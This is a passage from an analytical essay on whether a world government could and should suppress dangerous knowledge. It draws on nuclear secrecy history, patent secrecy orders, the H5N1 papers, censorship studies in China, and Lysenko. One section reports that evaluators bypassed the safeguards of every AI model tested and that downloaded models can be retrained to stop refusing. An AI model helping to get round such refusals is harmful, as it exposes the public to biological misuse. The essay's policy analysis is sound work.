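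A defender of free inquiry can reply that restriction may also be an irreversible mistake. A singleton might ban the research that would have stopped a plague, or impose a ban that nobody can ever lift. Which risk is worse depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose open research has a 1 percent chance of destroying civilization each decade. The chance of surviving a thousand years is then about 37 percent. If a singleton could halve the risk, that chance would rise to about 61 percent. Someone who considered a permanently bad singleton as terrible as destruction should then accept a singleton only if the chance of it being permanently bad were below about 40 percent. If the risk from open research were only 0.1 percent each decade, that limit would fall to about 5 percent.

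Mill argued that silencing discussion assumes infallibility, and his point still applies to whoever estimates the risk of a discovery. An official who says that a discovery would end the world may be wrong, and if he can forbid people to examine his reasons, they can't find out. This is a strong argument for letting critics check the estimate, but not for making the dangerous details public while they do.

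### Kitcher on who bears the cost

Inquiry can also harm people without killing them. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher considers research into whether people of some races, or of one sex, have less natural ability. Scientists who do such work often appeal to Mill. Kitcher replies that the freedom Mill valued most was each person's freedom to pursue a good life in their own way, and that some research can damage this freedom for people who already have less of it.

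His argument depends on two imbalances. If the public comes to believe that a disadvantaged group is naturally less able, the group's members may lose support and self-respect, whereas evidence of equality will gain them little. Prejudiced people will also tend to see weak or ambiguous evidence as support for their prejudice. Suppose the public would read a study as bad news for the group 60 percent of the time, however strong or weak the evidence was, and that bad news would do ten times as much harm as good news would do good. If good news is worth 1, the expected result is 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 10, or −5.6.

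Kitcher concludes that under these conditions scientists have a moral duty not to do the research. He still opposes a state ban, because people in a prejudiced society would take it as proof that the authorities were hiding an uncomfortable truth, which might strengthen the prejudice. A singleton's ban could backfire in the same way.

Critics of Kitcher can object that the disadvantaged group may need the research, because a careful study might refute a claim that people already believe. He answers that prejudiced people won't give such a study its proper weight. That claim is about a particular society and could stop being true there. If conditions improved, scientists could drop a duty they had accepted for themselves, but a law would stay in force until a government was willing to repeal it.

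### What free inquiry can concede

Mill himself accepted some limits on speech. In chapter 3 of *On Liberty*, he says that a newspaper may claim that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the law may punish someone who tells this to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. In chapter 5, he says he would not ban poisons, since they have innocent uses as well as criminal ones, but he would let the state require warning labels and make sellers record each buyer's name and stated purpose.

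A defender of free inquiry can treat a dangerous experiment in the same way. The biologist would be free to ask whether her frog fungus can infect other animals, but she might need a secure laboratory to find out, because an escaped fungus would harm people who never agreed to the risk. She might also have to withhold steps that would help an attacker. These rules limit what she does and which instructions she shares, but she may still reach a conclusion, make it public, and argue that the rules are foolish.

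Tabarrok similarly concedes that moderately stronger policing of a few technologies, such as nuclear weapons, might reduce some risks with little downside. But he generally prefers that governments speed up useful research, because mistakenly funding a project does less damage than mistakenly banning one.

Even with these concessions, the government must not be the only judge of its own restrictions. If officials classify the biologist's method, she needs to be able to appeal to an independent panel, which the draft treaty on superintelligence would not allow. Without that appeal, the officials would have the unchecked authority that Mill feared, and the laboratory rule would depend on their good will. Some philosophers, who define freedom as non-domination, would say that people in this position are unfree even if the officials never abuse their power.

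On Nielsen's planet these concessions might not be enough. The dangerous instructions there are hardly more than a fact about magnesium, so a chemist couldn't publish her conclusion and keep the method secret. Even a public hearing on whether to suppress the fact would reveal it. A defender of free inquiry would have to let a small group of independent chemists judge in private, or accept the risk of a fire that nobody could put out.

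## Whether dangerous knowledge can be kept back

On Nielsen's planet, a private hearing about magnesium would protect people only if none of the chemists talked and nobody else worked out the chemistry. Bostrom expects such secrets to fail fairly soon and calls censorship a stopgap, while dath ilan's Keepers rely on secrecy for generations. Governments' attempts to hide technical knowledge since the Second World War provide some evidence about how long secrets last and the drawbacks of keeping them.

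### Secrets that anyone can find by experiment

*Removing Knowledge* (Galison, 2004) describes a distinction American officials have made since 1945 between subjective and objective secrets. A subjective secret is something people have decided or done, such as the hour when paratroopers will land. It is short and easy to understand, and it loses its value once they land. An objective secret is a fact about nature or a technique that depends on such facts, such as the number of neutrons a uranium atom releases when it splits. It may take volumes to explain, and it stays true. An enemy usually needs an informant to learn the landing time, but can find the number of neutrons by experiment. Most of what a singleton would want to hide from its citizens consists of objective secrets.

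An early attempt at hiding objective secrets seemed to work. Before the United States entered the Second World War, nuclear physicists agreed to stop publishing on fission. Galison says the effect was immediate, because German scientists spent the war struggling with heavy water when graphite would have been far more useful. Historians also blame a mistaken German measurement that made graphite look unsuitable, so the agreement may have helped mainly by leaving that mistake uncorrected.

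The lack of publications was itself a clue, though. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from foreign journals, guessed that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union build one too.

After the war, Congress turned the physicists' agreement into law. Under the Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954, knowledge about nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning that it is secret from the moment someone writes it down, even if the writer has no security clearance and has never seen an official document. Galison points out that if he thought of a new design for part of a hydrogen bomb and wrote it down, he would be breaking the law by keeping the note. A singleton would need a rule like this to suppress discoveries made outside its own laboratories.

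### Whole fields and single facts

Secrecy on this scale is expensive. Galison estimates that American officials classified about 330 million pages in 2001 and released about a third as many. Harvard's libraries added about 60 million pages that year. He thinks the classified collection is five to ten times as large as the open literature in libraries, though he admits that experts' estimates differ enormously. Many of the classified pages presumably concern troops and budgets.

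The collection of classified material grows largely because a document that draws on secret information becomes secret too. In 2001 officials made 260,678 original decisions to classify something and 32,760,209 derivative ones, or about 126 for each original. Declassification is much slower. In 1995 the Department of Energy held some 280 million classified pages, which its reviewers would have needed 9,000 years to read.

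Galison thinks officials face a dilemma. If they classify a whole field, the secrets pile up faster than anyone can manage, and both industry and the government's own laboratories suffer. If they classify only the crucial facts, people can work them out from what is left, just as they can still read a picture with a few pixels removed. The price of highly enriched uranium stayed secret until 1955, presumably because it gave clues to how the plants worked.

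A narrow rule can come late, as it does with new ways of separating uranium isotopes. The government needs universities and companies to help develop such a method, so it leaves the work open at first and makes it secret once the method can produce useful quantities. By then, Galison says, journal articles have been written about the method and graduate students know how to use it.

### Three physicists and a library

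In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, began the "Nth Country Experiment" to test how much protection secrecy still provided. It asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design an atomic bomb using only publicly available information. They could communicate with their supervisors only in writing, because a supervisor's reaction might have told them that they were on the right track. The National Security Archive (2025) has published newly declassified records of the experiment.

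The laboratory expected the work to take a year. It took about three, ending in April 1967 with a "hypothetical test" of a finished design that a machine shop could have followed. After their last briefing, the physicists learned that their bomb would have exploded with roughly the force of the one dropped on Hiroshima. Their bomb was too big for a missile but would have fitted on a truck.

So secrecy no longer stopped talented people from producing a workable design. These three were all in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, though, and the weapons designer who managed the experiment doubted that any three physicists could have done it. They also had access to the laboratory's computers.

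More importantly, they only had to produce a design. An appendix to their report estimated that plants to make the plutonium would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year to run with several hundred staff. The National Security Archive considers obtaining such material the biggest barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons, as the Acheson-Lilienthal committee had expected in 1946.

Unlike the scientists who built the first bomb, the three physicists knew from the start that it was possible, and no censor could have kept that from them after Hiroshima. They could also draw on two decades of published work about explosives, reactors and shock waves, most of which had ordinary uses.

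The government still withholds the experiment's bibliography. Anyone could have read the books and papers it lists, but the list would show which ones mattered. Hiding a reading list might therefore help somewhat to suppress a bomb design, even after everything on the list is public.

### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 a small left-wing magazine, the *Progressive*, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland that explained in outline how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the explanation together from public sources and interviews. The government sued, and in March a federal judge forbade publication, which American courts almost never do. During the case, a researcher for the defense found a secret weapons report mistakenly placed on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much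 of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November.

Galison discussed the case on a panel with some of the magazine's former supporters, published as Galison, Navasky and colleagues (2010), in *What We Have Learned about Limiting Knowledge in a Democracy*. He thinks both sides exaggerated. The article contained little technical detail, and the government's attempt to stop Morland revealed more than he had. The magazine's readers would have had no way to tell whether his theory was correct, but the government more or less confirmed it by going to court to suppress it.

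On the same panel, Galison said he would still keep instructions for chemical weapons off the internet, because a student with moderate skill could follow some of them. An outline of a hydrogen bomb, by contrast, is useless without plutonium and a weapons factory. Secrecy matters most when someone needs little beyond the instructions to make a weapon, but those are also the instructions that the most people could work out and test for themselves, which makes them harder to keep secret.

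### How often people make the same discovery

Even if a secret never leaks, somebody else may discover it. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently at about the same time. According to Kelly (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. Five men had claims to inventing the steamboat, and at least six to inventing the electric railway. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that once railways and electric motors existed, somebody was bound to combine them.

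The idea that different people often make the same discovery independently is supported by its own history. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, pointed out that people had been rediscovering it for at least a century and a half, among them Macaulay, Engels and Einstein. Merton thought simultaneous discovery was the normal case, and that when a discovery has only one discoverer, it is usually because the others heard about it and stopped. The historian John Hedley Brooke summarizes this view as single discoveries being "merely forestalled multiples".

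A list of duplicate discoveries can't show how common they are, because it leaves out everything that only one person discovered. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects attempts to avoid this problem. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 63 percent said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once. Their answers about current work imply a risk of about 2.5 percent per project. Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, deposit their results in a shared database before they publish, so duplicates are easy to count. About 2.9 percent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. In American patents, official disputes over who invented something first affected only about 0.02 percent of applications.

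These rates give a rough idea of how much delay secrecy buys. If the chance that somebody else makes a suppressed discovery is p each year, the chance that nobody has made it after n years is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The secret has a 67 percent chance of surviving 20 years when p is 2 percent, and a 54 percent chance when p is 3 percent. But Clancy thinks important discoveries are much harder to keep secret, and suggests 10 percent a year as an illustration. The chance of surviving 20 years is then 12 percent, and half of such secrets would get out in less than seven years.

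There is good evidence that important problems attract more people. In the protein database, the most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one, and biologists could predict fairly well which proteins others would care about. Secrecy therefore delays a discovery less when everyone can foresee its importance than when its importance becomes clear only afterward. The frog biologist's result was a surprise of this second kind. If she were the only person studying resistance to that fungus, suppressing her result might hide it for decades, but the authorities wouldn't know to look for it either.

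Long political separations also suggest that ideas can stay hidden for a generation. During the First World War, scientists on each side cited the other side's papers about 85 percent less than before, and the two groups gradually turned to different subjects. In 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis said that a Soviet colleague had helped him with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, even though he had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Soviet mathematicians had been working on such problems for years.

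### What the patent office hid during the war

Secrecy can also hold back people who would have done something useful with the information. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used American patent secrecy orders to study both effects. From July 1940 the patent office could order inventors to keep their inventions secret. Those who disobeyed risked two years in prison and a fine of $10,000, and they could not appeal. By June 1945 the office had issued 11,182 of these orders, for inventions such as radar, code machines and synthetic rubber. It lifted nearly all of the remaining orders on November 30, 1945.

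Gross traced 8,475 of the orders in government archives. Officials had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy, so he couldn't simply compare secret patents with others. He relied instead on the orders' shared end date. An invention from 1940 usually stayed secret for years and one from the spring of 1945 for months, so any harm from secrecy should be worse for the earlier inventions. He could also look at about 19,000 applications that officials had considered for secrecy but left alone.

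To find out whether the secrecy orders worked, Gross tracked new technical words from the titles of secret patents, such as "radar", "fission" and "penicillin", through later patents and Google's collection of scanned books. Before 1945, writers used these words no more often than new words from other patents. Then their use jumped and stayed high. In the scanned books, there was no such jump for words from patents that officials had considered making secret but didn't.

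This is good evidence that the orders kept inventions out of print, though military censorship was also helping. It is weaker evidence that they kept inventions from the enemy, because a German engineer who learned about a secret device would not have published a book on it. Gross also excluded the atomic bomb project's patents, most of which stayed secret after 1945. By then, Soviet spies had obtained many of the project's secrets.

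The secrecy orders had considerable drawbacks. Companies that had received many of them were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest for small companies and those without a government research contract. Almost none of the chemical terms from secret patents appear in Du Pont's catalogs for 1944 and 1946, compared with about a tenth of the terms from patents that officials had never considered for secrecy.

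Secrecy also held back later inventors. Among companies without government contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited eventually than those from 1940. The difference came from inventions made three or four years later, and it then faded, so Gross thinks the country lost one generation of follow-up inventions but did not permanently lose the original ideas. He found no such loss among government contractors, perhaps because they could ask permission to share a secret invention with people who needed it.

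The orders behind all this mostly lasted less than five years. If a singleton never lifted its orders, the missing generation might never be made up. The singleton might also stop hearing about inventions. Officials who discussed a peacetime version in August 1945 feared that inventors would avoid the patent office altogether. A company that can keep its own secrets has little reason to show the government an invention it may confiscate.

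### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, independently altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers use ferrets as substitutes for people in flu experiments. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person.

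A panel that advises the American government on dangerous biology read both papers before publication. In December 2011 the government announced that the panel had recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* print the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Scientists with a good reason to see those details would get them separately.

This was hard to arrange. Fouchier had already described his findings at a conference in Malta in September, and nobody had a system for deciding which scientists in which countries should receive the missing pages. In January 2012, flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of work for 60 days, though it lasted a year. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting, most of them flu experts, favored publishing both papers in full after a delay.

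When the American panel reconsidered at the end of March, it had revised versions of both papers, and Fouchier had explained that his virus was less deadly to ferrets than press reports had suggested. The panel voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The Dutch government had insisted that Fouchier needed an export license to send his paper abroad, and it granted one in April. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June, so the request to withhold the details had delayed the papers by about half a year.

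Nobody is known to have used either paper to do harm. The panel may still have been right to worry, because an attack might be unlikely in any given decade and still be a terrible risk. But the dispute shows that restrictions should start before a paper is finished. The US National Institutes of Health had paid for both projects, and before funding them it could have asked the researchers what they would do with a dangerous result. The government later moved its controls to this earlier stage. It stopped funding some experiments of this kind from October 2014 until December 2017, then resumed funding them with an extra review.

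### AI systems as gatekeepers

A journal decides once whether to publish something, but an AI system can decide whether to answer each person who asks, and its developer can also keep it from learning the subject at all. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested keeping knowledge out of training in *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025). They removed documents related to biological threats from the training text and then trained fairly small language models from scratch. These models did much worse on those subjects than models trained on unfiltered text, and just as well on others. The filtered models also resisted the researchers' attempts to restore the knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. But a model could use the missing information if somebody included it in the question, so filtering would protect much less if the model could search the internet.

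Most developers also train their systems to refuse dangerous requests. Early in 2025, Anthropic reported that additional filters had reduced the success rate of attempts to trick its model from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested, though this was getting harder. Its experts needed ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards on biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later.

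Refusals protect much less once people can download a model, because they can retrain it to stop refusing and the developer can't take it back. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If a developer makes a closed model refuse to use a dangerous ability, people can expect a similar ability in an open model about four months later, unless the open model's developer filtered its training text.

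How much this matters depends on whether an AI's answers help people do anything. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial, published in February 2026, of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. Both groups tried a series of tasks that virologists perform. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the main tasks. With so few successes, the trial couldn't rule out a moderate benefit, and the AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The models of late 2026 are also much more capable than those tested.

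People with AI do far better on work done entirely on a computer. In another study from February 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave novices written biology problems and found that those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Nearly 90 percent of the participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Together, the two studies suggest that AI can already teach a novice much of what an expert would write down, and that manual skill is a separate obstacle. Restrictions on knowledge did not create that obstacle, and better robots or video instruction might remove it.

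A gatekeeper can also give different people different answers. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers published a paper in *Science* about weaknesses in the software that DNA companies use to catch dangerous orders. The team left the most sensitive data with a nonprofit organization, which gives it only to researchers whose identity and purpose it has checked. The American panel had wanted roughly this arrangement for the bird flu papers but had no way to set it up. An AI company can do the same by having its model answer some questions only for approved laboratories. It is too early to know how well either arrangement resists someone who patiently poses as a legitimate researcher.

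### Without a rival state

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, only four years after Hiroshima. It had spies, thousands of scientists and a strong reason to hurry. A singleton would have no rival government that could hire spies, or notice that journals had stopped publishing on a subject and start its own program. It could also have controlled the bird flu papers more easily, because one authority would have governed both laboratories and no export license would have been necessary. It could forbid anyone from releasing an open model, but it could not recall copies already downloaded.

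A singleton could also make rediscovery less likely. Merton warned governments not to treat duplicate research as waste, because simultaneous discoveries look inevitable only while enough people are working on the problem. If a government pays for only one or two projects, he wrote, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a while. A singleton could deliberately do what Merton warned against. Suppose a discovery has a 10 percent chance of being made each year and the authorities cut the number of researchers in the field by 90 percent. If the researchers are equally able and work independently, the chance that nobody makes the discovery in 20 years rises from 12 to 81 percent. If only one state among many did this, it would mostly just leave the discovery to the others.

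Those who remain in the field could still leak the secret. If the chance of a leak were 2 percent a year, the secret's chance of lasting 20 years would fall from 81 to 54 percent. Shrinking the field would also leave fewer people who might find a defense.

A singleton might even be able to make people forget how to build some weapons. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons design depends on judgment and practical skill that people learn from one another. If a generation of designers retired without training successors, anyone working from their documents would have to reinvent part of the craft. No nuclear state will let this happen while its rivals keep their designers in practice, but a singleton would have no rivals. The Nth Country Experiment suggests that talented newcomers could recover much of the theory in a few years, though its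 physicists never had to build anything.

A singleton could probably hold back knowledge that is useful only to someone with a large factory, and for much longer than any state could. It would have more trouble with discoveries that one clever person could make with a library and ordinary equipment, like the "easy nukes" Bostrom imagines. More capable AI would increase the number of such discoveries, because an AI that can do research gives one person the help of a large laboratory. To prevent rediscovery, a singleton would have to count every copy of that AI as another scientist in the field.

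## What restriction does to a society's ability to correct itself

A singleton that can keep dangerous knowledge from people for decades can also keep them from discovering its mistakes. To correct a ruler's mistake, somebody must notice that something is wrong, work out why, tell other people, and get the ruler to change course or step down. Researchers have measured how restrictions affect some of these steps, but only in countries that had other countries around them. A singleton would have none around it, so the results need some adjustment before they apply to it.

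### Whether people notice

Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new high school politics textbooks, with different provinces starting in different years. The government openly wanted to shape pupils' beliefs. The new books say that a government with authority must obey the law, and that political participation is orderly only under the Communist Party's leadership. The word "election" appears 120 times in the new books, up from twice in the old ones.

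In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) used the uneven timing to estimate how the books affected students' attitudes. They surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University in 2013. Two students from the same province who started high school a year apart could have studied entirely different books. Cantoni and colleagues measured how much attitudes differed between such students, then subtracted the difference between the same age groups in provinces that didn't switch in those years.

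Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought bribery was less common, considered China more democratic, and were more skeptical of free markets. These differences were mostly 10 to 20 percent of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people vary. Cantoni and colleagues calculated that, on the median question, the books won over 8 percent of the students who didn't already hold the view the government wanted. The books did not make students keener to protect the environment, and had no clear effect on their sense of national or ethnic identity.

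The survey answers about bribery are the most relevant to whether a society can correct its mistakes. Students from the same province who were a year apart in school had dealt with much the same police, courts and doctors. If those with the new textbooks thought bribes were rarer, at least one group was misjudging how common they were. The survey can't show which group was closer to the truth. But a government that can make corruption look rarer without reducing it will receive fewer complaints and know less about its own officials.

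Only about 19 percent of Peking University's undergraduates completed the survey. A follow-up with 347 students who had not taken part gave results in the same direction on 8 of 12 measures. Students at this university learn their textbooks unusually well, but they also have a reputation for being liberal and critical, so the effect on other pupils could be larger or smaller. Cantoni and colleagues found no significant sign that foreign media protected students from the textbooks' influence. A singleton's pupils might therefore be no easier to persuade in school, though they would have fewer chances to change their minds afterward.

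### Evidence that nobody looks for

China's government blocks many foreign news sites, but people can buy software that gets around the block. For *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) gave some Beijing university students this software free for 18 months and recorded which foreign sites they visited. For the first four months, they also encouraged some of the students to read foreign news, first with newsletters and then with quizzes that offered small cash rewards. The study included roughly 1,400 students according to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a Stanford University summary, and 1,800 according to Chen and Yang's 2018 draft.

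Access alone had little effect. Nearly half of the students never used the software, according to the draft, and fewer than 5 percent of those without encouragement used it to read foreign news. Encouraged students went from spending almost no time on the *New York Times* Chinese site to 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading after the rewards stopped. For comparison, American subscribers spend about 13 minutes a week on the newspaper's site. About 23 percent of the newly exposed students later paid to keep their access. Fear of punishment doesn't easily explain the earlier lack of interest, because a quiz doesn't make reading any safer. Chen and Yang think the students had underestimated the value of the blocked sites.

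Because of what they read, they knew more about protests in Hong Kong, expected slower economic growth, and reported 21 percent less trust in the government. But the news didn't spread far, since if one student learned of a sensitive event, her roommate was only about 13 percentage points more likely to know about it. Chen and Yang calculated that censorship could survive even if many more students had free access, but not if everyone also received the encouragement. Yang said in an American Economic Association article that people need to be told where to look.

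A singleton could therefore leave an embarrassing report in every public library and suffer little for it. A legal right to read corrects few mistakes unless teachers, journalists or political opponents also point people to what is worth reading. In the experiment, foreign newspapers did much of this, and the Chinese government could not dismiss their editors. Under a singleton, it would have to be done by people under the singleton's own authority.

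The experiment did not test whether informed students get a government to correct its mistakes. Informed students were 64 percent more likely than other students to plan on graduate school abroad, which suggests that many preferred to leave. Citizens of a singleton could not leave, so some might put their effort into reform, while others might decide that there was no point in being informed.

### Questions people stop asking

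Surveillance can discourage people from reading things that nobody has blocked. Edward Snowden's disclosures about American internet surveillance, which began in June 2013, gave researchers a way to measure this. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. He chose subjects from the Department of Homeland Security's list of terrorism-related keywords. Average monthly views fell from about 2.8 million before the disclosures to 2.2 million afterward, a drop of nearly a fifth.

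Some of this decline would probably have happened anyway, because views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15 percent in June 2013. Views of the terrorism articles fell by about 25 percent, so roughly 10 percentage points of that drop could be due to surveillance.

The 25 percent figure excludes the article on Hamas, which attracted huge numbers of readers during fighting in Gaza in November 2012 and July 2014. With that article included, the immediate drop is larger, about 30 percent, but the long-term trend does not change significantly, whereas without it a rising trend turns into a falling one. Leaving it out is reasonable because the fighting had nothing to do with surveillance, but the evidence for a lasting effect is still weaker than the evidence for the initial drop because it depends on this choice.

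Reading these articles was legal. People who avoid the subject of terrorism are less able to judge whether their government's measures against it are sensible, including the surveillance itself. But page views don't show who stopped reading, so Penney cannot tell whether a researcher dropped a question or a casual reader chose another topic. Bostrom's "freedom tags" would watch people much more closely than the American government did, which might discourage more reading. But people might get used to the tags, as some researchers expect them to get used to being watched online.

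Snowden flew to Hong Kong, gave journalists there his documents about the surveillance, and later found refuge in Russia. Under a singleton, he would have had to stay within reach of the government he exposed.

### Losing other people's science

The First World War cut scientists off from much of the research done on the other side. Journals arrived late or not at all, organizers canceled international conferences, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted their German colleagues. Scientists on each side largely stopped citing the other side's new papers. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measured how this affected the scientists' own work.

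The study compared scientists who had relied on the best research from the enemy side with scientists who had relied on research from their own country. In the United States, biochemists were in the first group and biologists in the second. After 1914, the biochemists' output of papers fell by about 30 percent relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had relied on enemy research also produced less Nobel-nominated work and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

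The war disrupted science in many other ways, but comparing scientists in the same country controls for much of that disruption. The results also held when Iaria and colleagues left out the chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons. Scientists kept citing the other side's prewar papers, which suggests they didn't know about the newer ones, rather than that they refused to cite an enemy.

Scientists who had relied on the top 1 percent of research lost at least twice as much productivity as those who had relied on the top 3 percent. A censor could therefore do a lot of damage by withholding only a few of a field's best papers. American patent secrecy in the next war likewise held back inventors who could have built on the hidden inventions.

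A singleton might protect science from this kind of loss, because it would have no hostile camps and could let every laboratory read nearly everything. But its own bans would be harder to recover from. German biochemists kept working during the war, so their American colleagues could learn from that work when contact resumed. If a singleton banned a subject everywhere and later lifted the ban, scientists would have no research from elsewhere to learn from.

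### Lysenko and Soviet genetics

Soviet genetics is the best-known case of a government suppressing a science and later restoring it. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, became famous in the late 1920s for chilling moist seeds so that farmers could sow winter wheat in spring. He later claimed that such treatments could change what plants inherit, and he denied that genes exist. Much of his evidence came from questionnaires that collective farms filled in, and their managers had good reason to report success.

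Geneticists argued publicly with Lysenko for several years. In 1940 the secret police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the Soviet Union's leading plant geneticist, and he died in prison in 1943. In August 1948, Lysenko told a meeting of the agricultural academy that the party's Central Committee had approved his report. Universities dismissed geneticists and stopped teaching genetics, and laboratories destroyed their stocks of fruit flies, so a biologist who found evidence against Lysenko could safely share it with hardly anyone.

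Geneticists abroad continued their research, and their results reached the Soviet Union through scientists in other fields. In 1955, about 300 scientists signed a letter to the party leadership criticizing Lysenko. The following year the physicist Igor Tamm lectured in Moscow on the structure of DNA, which James Watson and Francis Crick had worked out in England in 1953. Igor Kurchatov, who had led the Soviet atomic bomb project, later sheltered geneticists in his own institute. Soviet officials could also see what their country's farms were missing. In 1955, a Soviet delegation visited Iowa and inspected the high-yielding hybrid corn that American farmers grew, which breeders made by a method Lysenko had opposed.

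The physicists could speak more freely than biologists because the government needed them for the arms race. A singleton would have no arms race, so it might not need any scientists enough to let them speak freely.

Foreign success alone did not end Lysenko's influence. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, bought American hybrid seed but kept protecting Lysenko until Khrushchev's own colleagues removed him from power in October 1964. A commission then inspected Lysenko's experimental farm and found that its records did not support his claims about breeding cows for richer milk. Lysenko lost his post as head of the Institute of Genetics in 1965, seventeen years after the ban.

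A singleton could carry out the same inspection if an official wanted to know the answer, because comparing a farm's records with its director's claims requires no foreign help. Rebuilding the science would be harder. Soviet biologists had seventeen years of foreign research to learn from. If every country had banned genetics in 1948, those biologists would have had to start again from prewar books and the memories of elderly colleagues.

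Lysenko's supporters banned genetics and required scientists to accept a false theory in its place. A singleton that forbade a few experiments with deadly germs would not be imposing a false theory. But if it closed the whole field, officials could make false claims about germs and nobody would have the training to contradict them.

### How a world state could last

In the cases from China, America and the Soviet Union, the government that made mistakes still had to coexist with other governments. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bryan Caplan considers what would happen if there were no others. He thinks ordinary people can rarely overthrow a totalitarian government. Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war. The Soviet Union and Maoist China changed mainly because the men who succeeded Stalin and Mao were less committed to the system.

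A world state could not lose a war to another country, and its future leaders would have no freer neighbors to make them doubt the system. The remaining weakness is succession, since every dictator dies and may choose his heir badly. Caplan thinks technology could reduce this problem too, by letting rulers live much longer or by using brain scans and genetic tests to find truly loyal successors.

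Caplan estimates a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25 percent if only one remains. These numbers are guesses, but the gap between them shows how heavily his argument relies on the existence of other countries.

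Controlling education could help a ruler produce successors who will preserve the system. Many of China's future leaders will come from among the Peking University students whom Cantoni and colleagues surveyed, and a new set of textbooks made those students trust officials more. But the effect was modest, and a dictator would be unwise to rely on it. Some graduates would still have doubts, and a single doubter who reached the top might change the system, as Mikhail Gorbachev did.

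*Singleton* is less pessimistic about history. It gives its author's informal impression that dictatorships are not very stable, and that governments tend to get worse soon after a violent change of regime but seldom after the first few generations of leaders. It adds that surveillance cameras had not turned Britain into a tyranny. It also says that historians would need to check these claims, and questions whether Britain would have become a democracy as quickly without revolutionary France nearby. If the impression is right, a singleton is most dangerous just after it forms. An emergency might then tempt it to restrict inquiry broadly, before anyone had tested whether its courts or voters could make it stop.

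### The lock-in paradox

The obvious remedy is to guarantee that people can always criticize the government and change its policies, but the guarantee itself must then be hard to change. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox. Lock-in is a state in which a society can no longer change its values or institutions. MacAskill thinks people may have to lock in some institutions that keep everything else open in order to prevent it.

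He would like a world in which many societies try different ways of living, and better moral views gradually win by argument. People would need free speech to hear the arguments and free movement to leave a society that treated them badly. They would also need a way to prevent one society from conquering the rest or outgrowing them. A world government might be able to enforce such rules, but only if no later majority could easily abolish them.

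Article 79 of Germany's constitution, for example, forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, because its drafters remembered how the Nazis had dismantled an earlier constitution by largely legal means. Another article allows Germans to replace the whole constitution by a free decision, so Article 79 doesn't bind them forever.

A permanent rule about inquiry would be hard to write. Suppose a world constitution says that anyone may publish anything, and that nobody can amend this rule. If someone then discovers how to make a nuclear bomb from glass and a battery, the authorities must break the constitution or allow the recipe to spread. Suppose the permanent rule instead lets a panel suppress any recipe for mass destruction. A corrupt panel could call a political pamphlet a recipe, and nobody could abolish the panel. Making only the means of correction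 permanent would be safer, such as the right to challenge any restriction before judges whom the government did not choose. People could then change the list of forbidden recipes as they learned more.

Even this might be a mistake, and mistakes about how a society corrects itself are the hardest to fix. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organization Forethought, MacAskill argues that such mistakes could last far longer than in the past. Constitutions have usually changed because the people who wrote them died and later judges interpreted them differently. Advanced AI could remove both causes. People could build AI systems designed to understand and enforce a constitution, then keep copies of the original systems to settle disputes. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain what they meant by the American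 Constitution.

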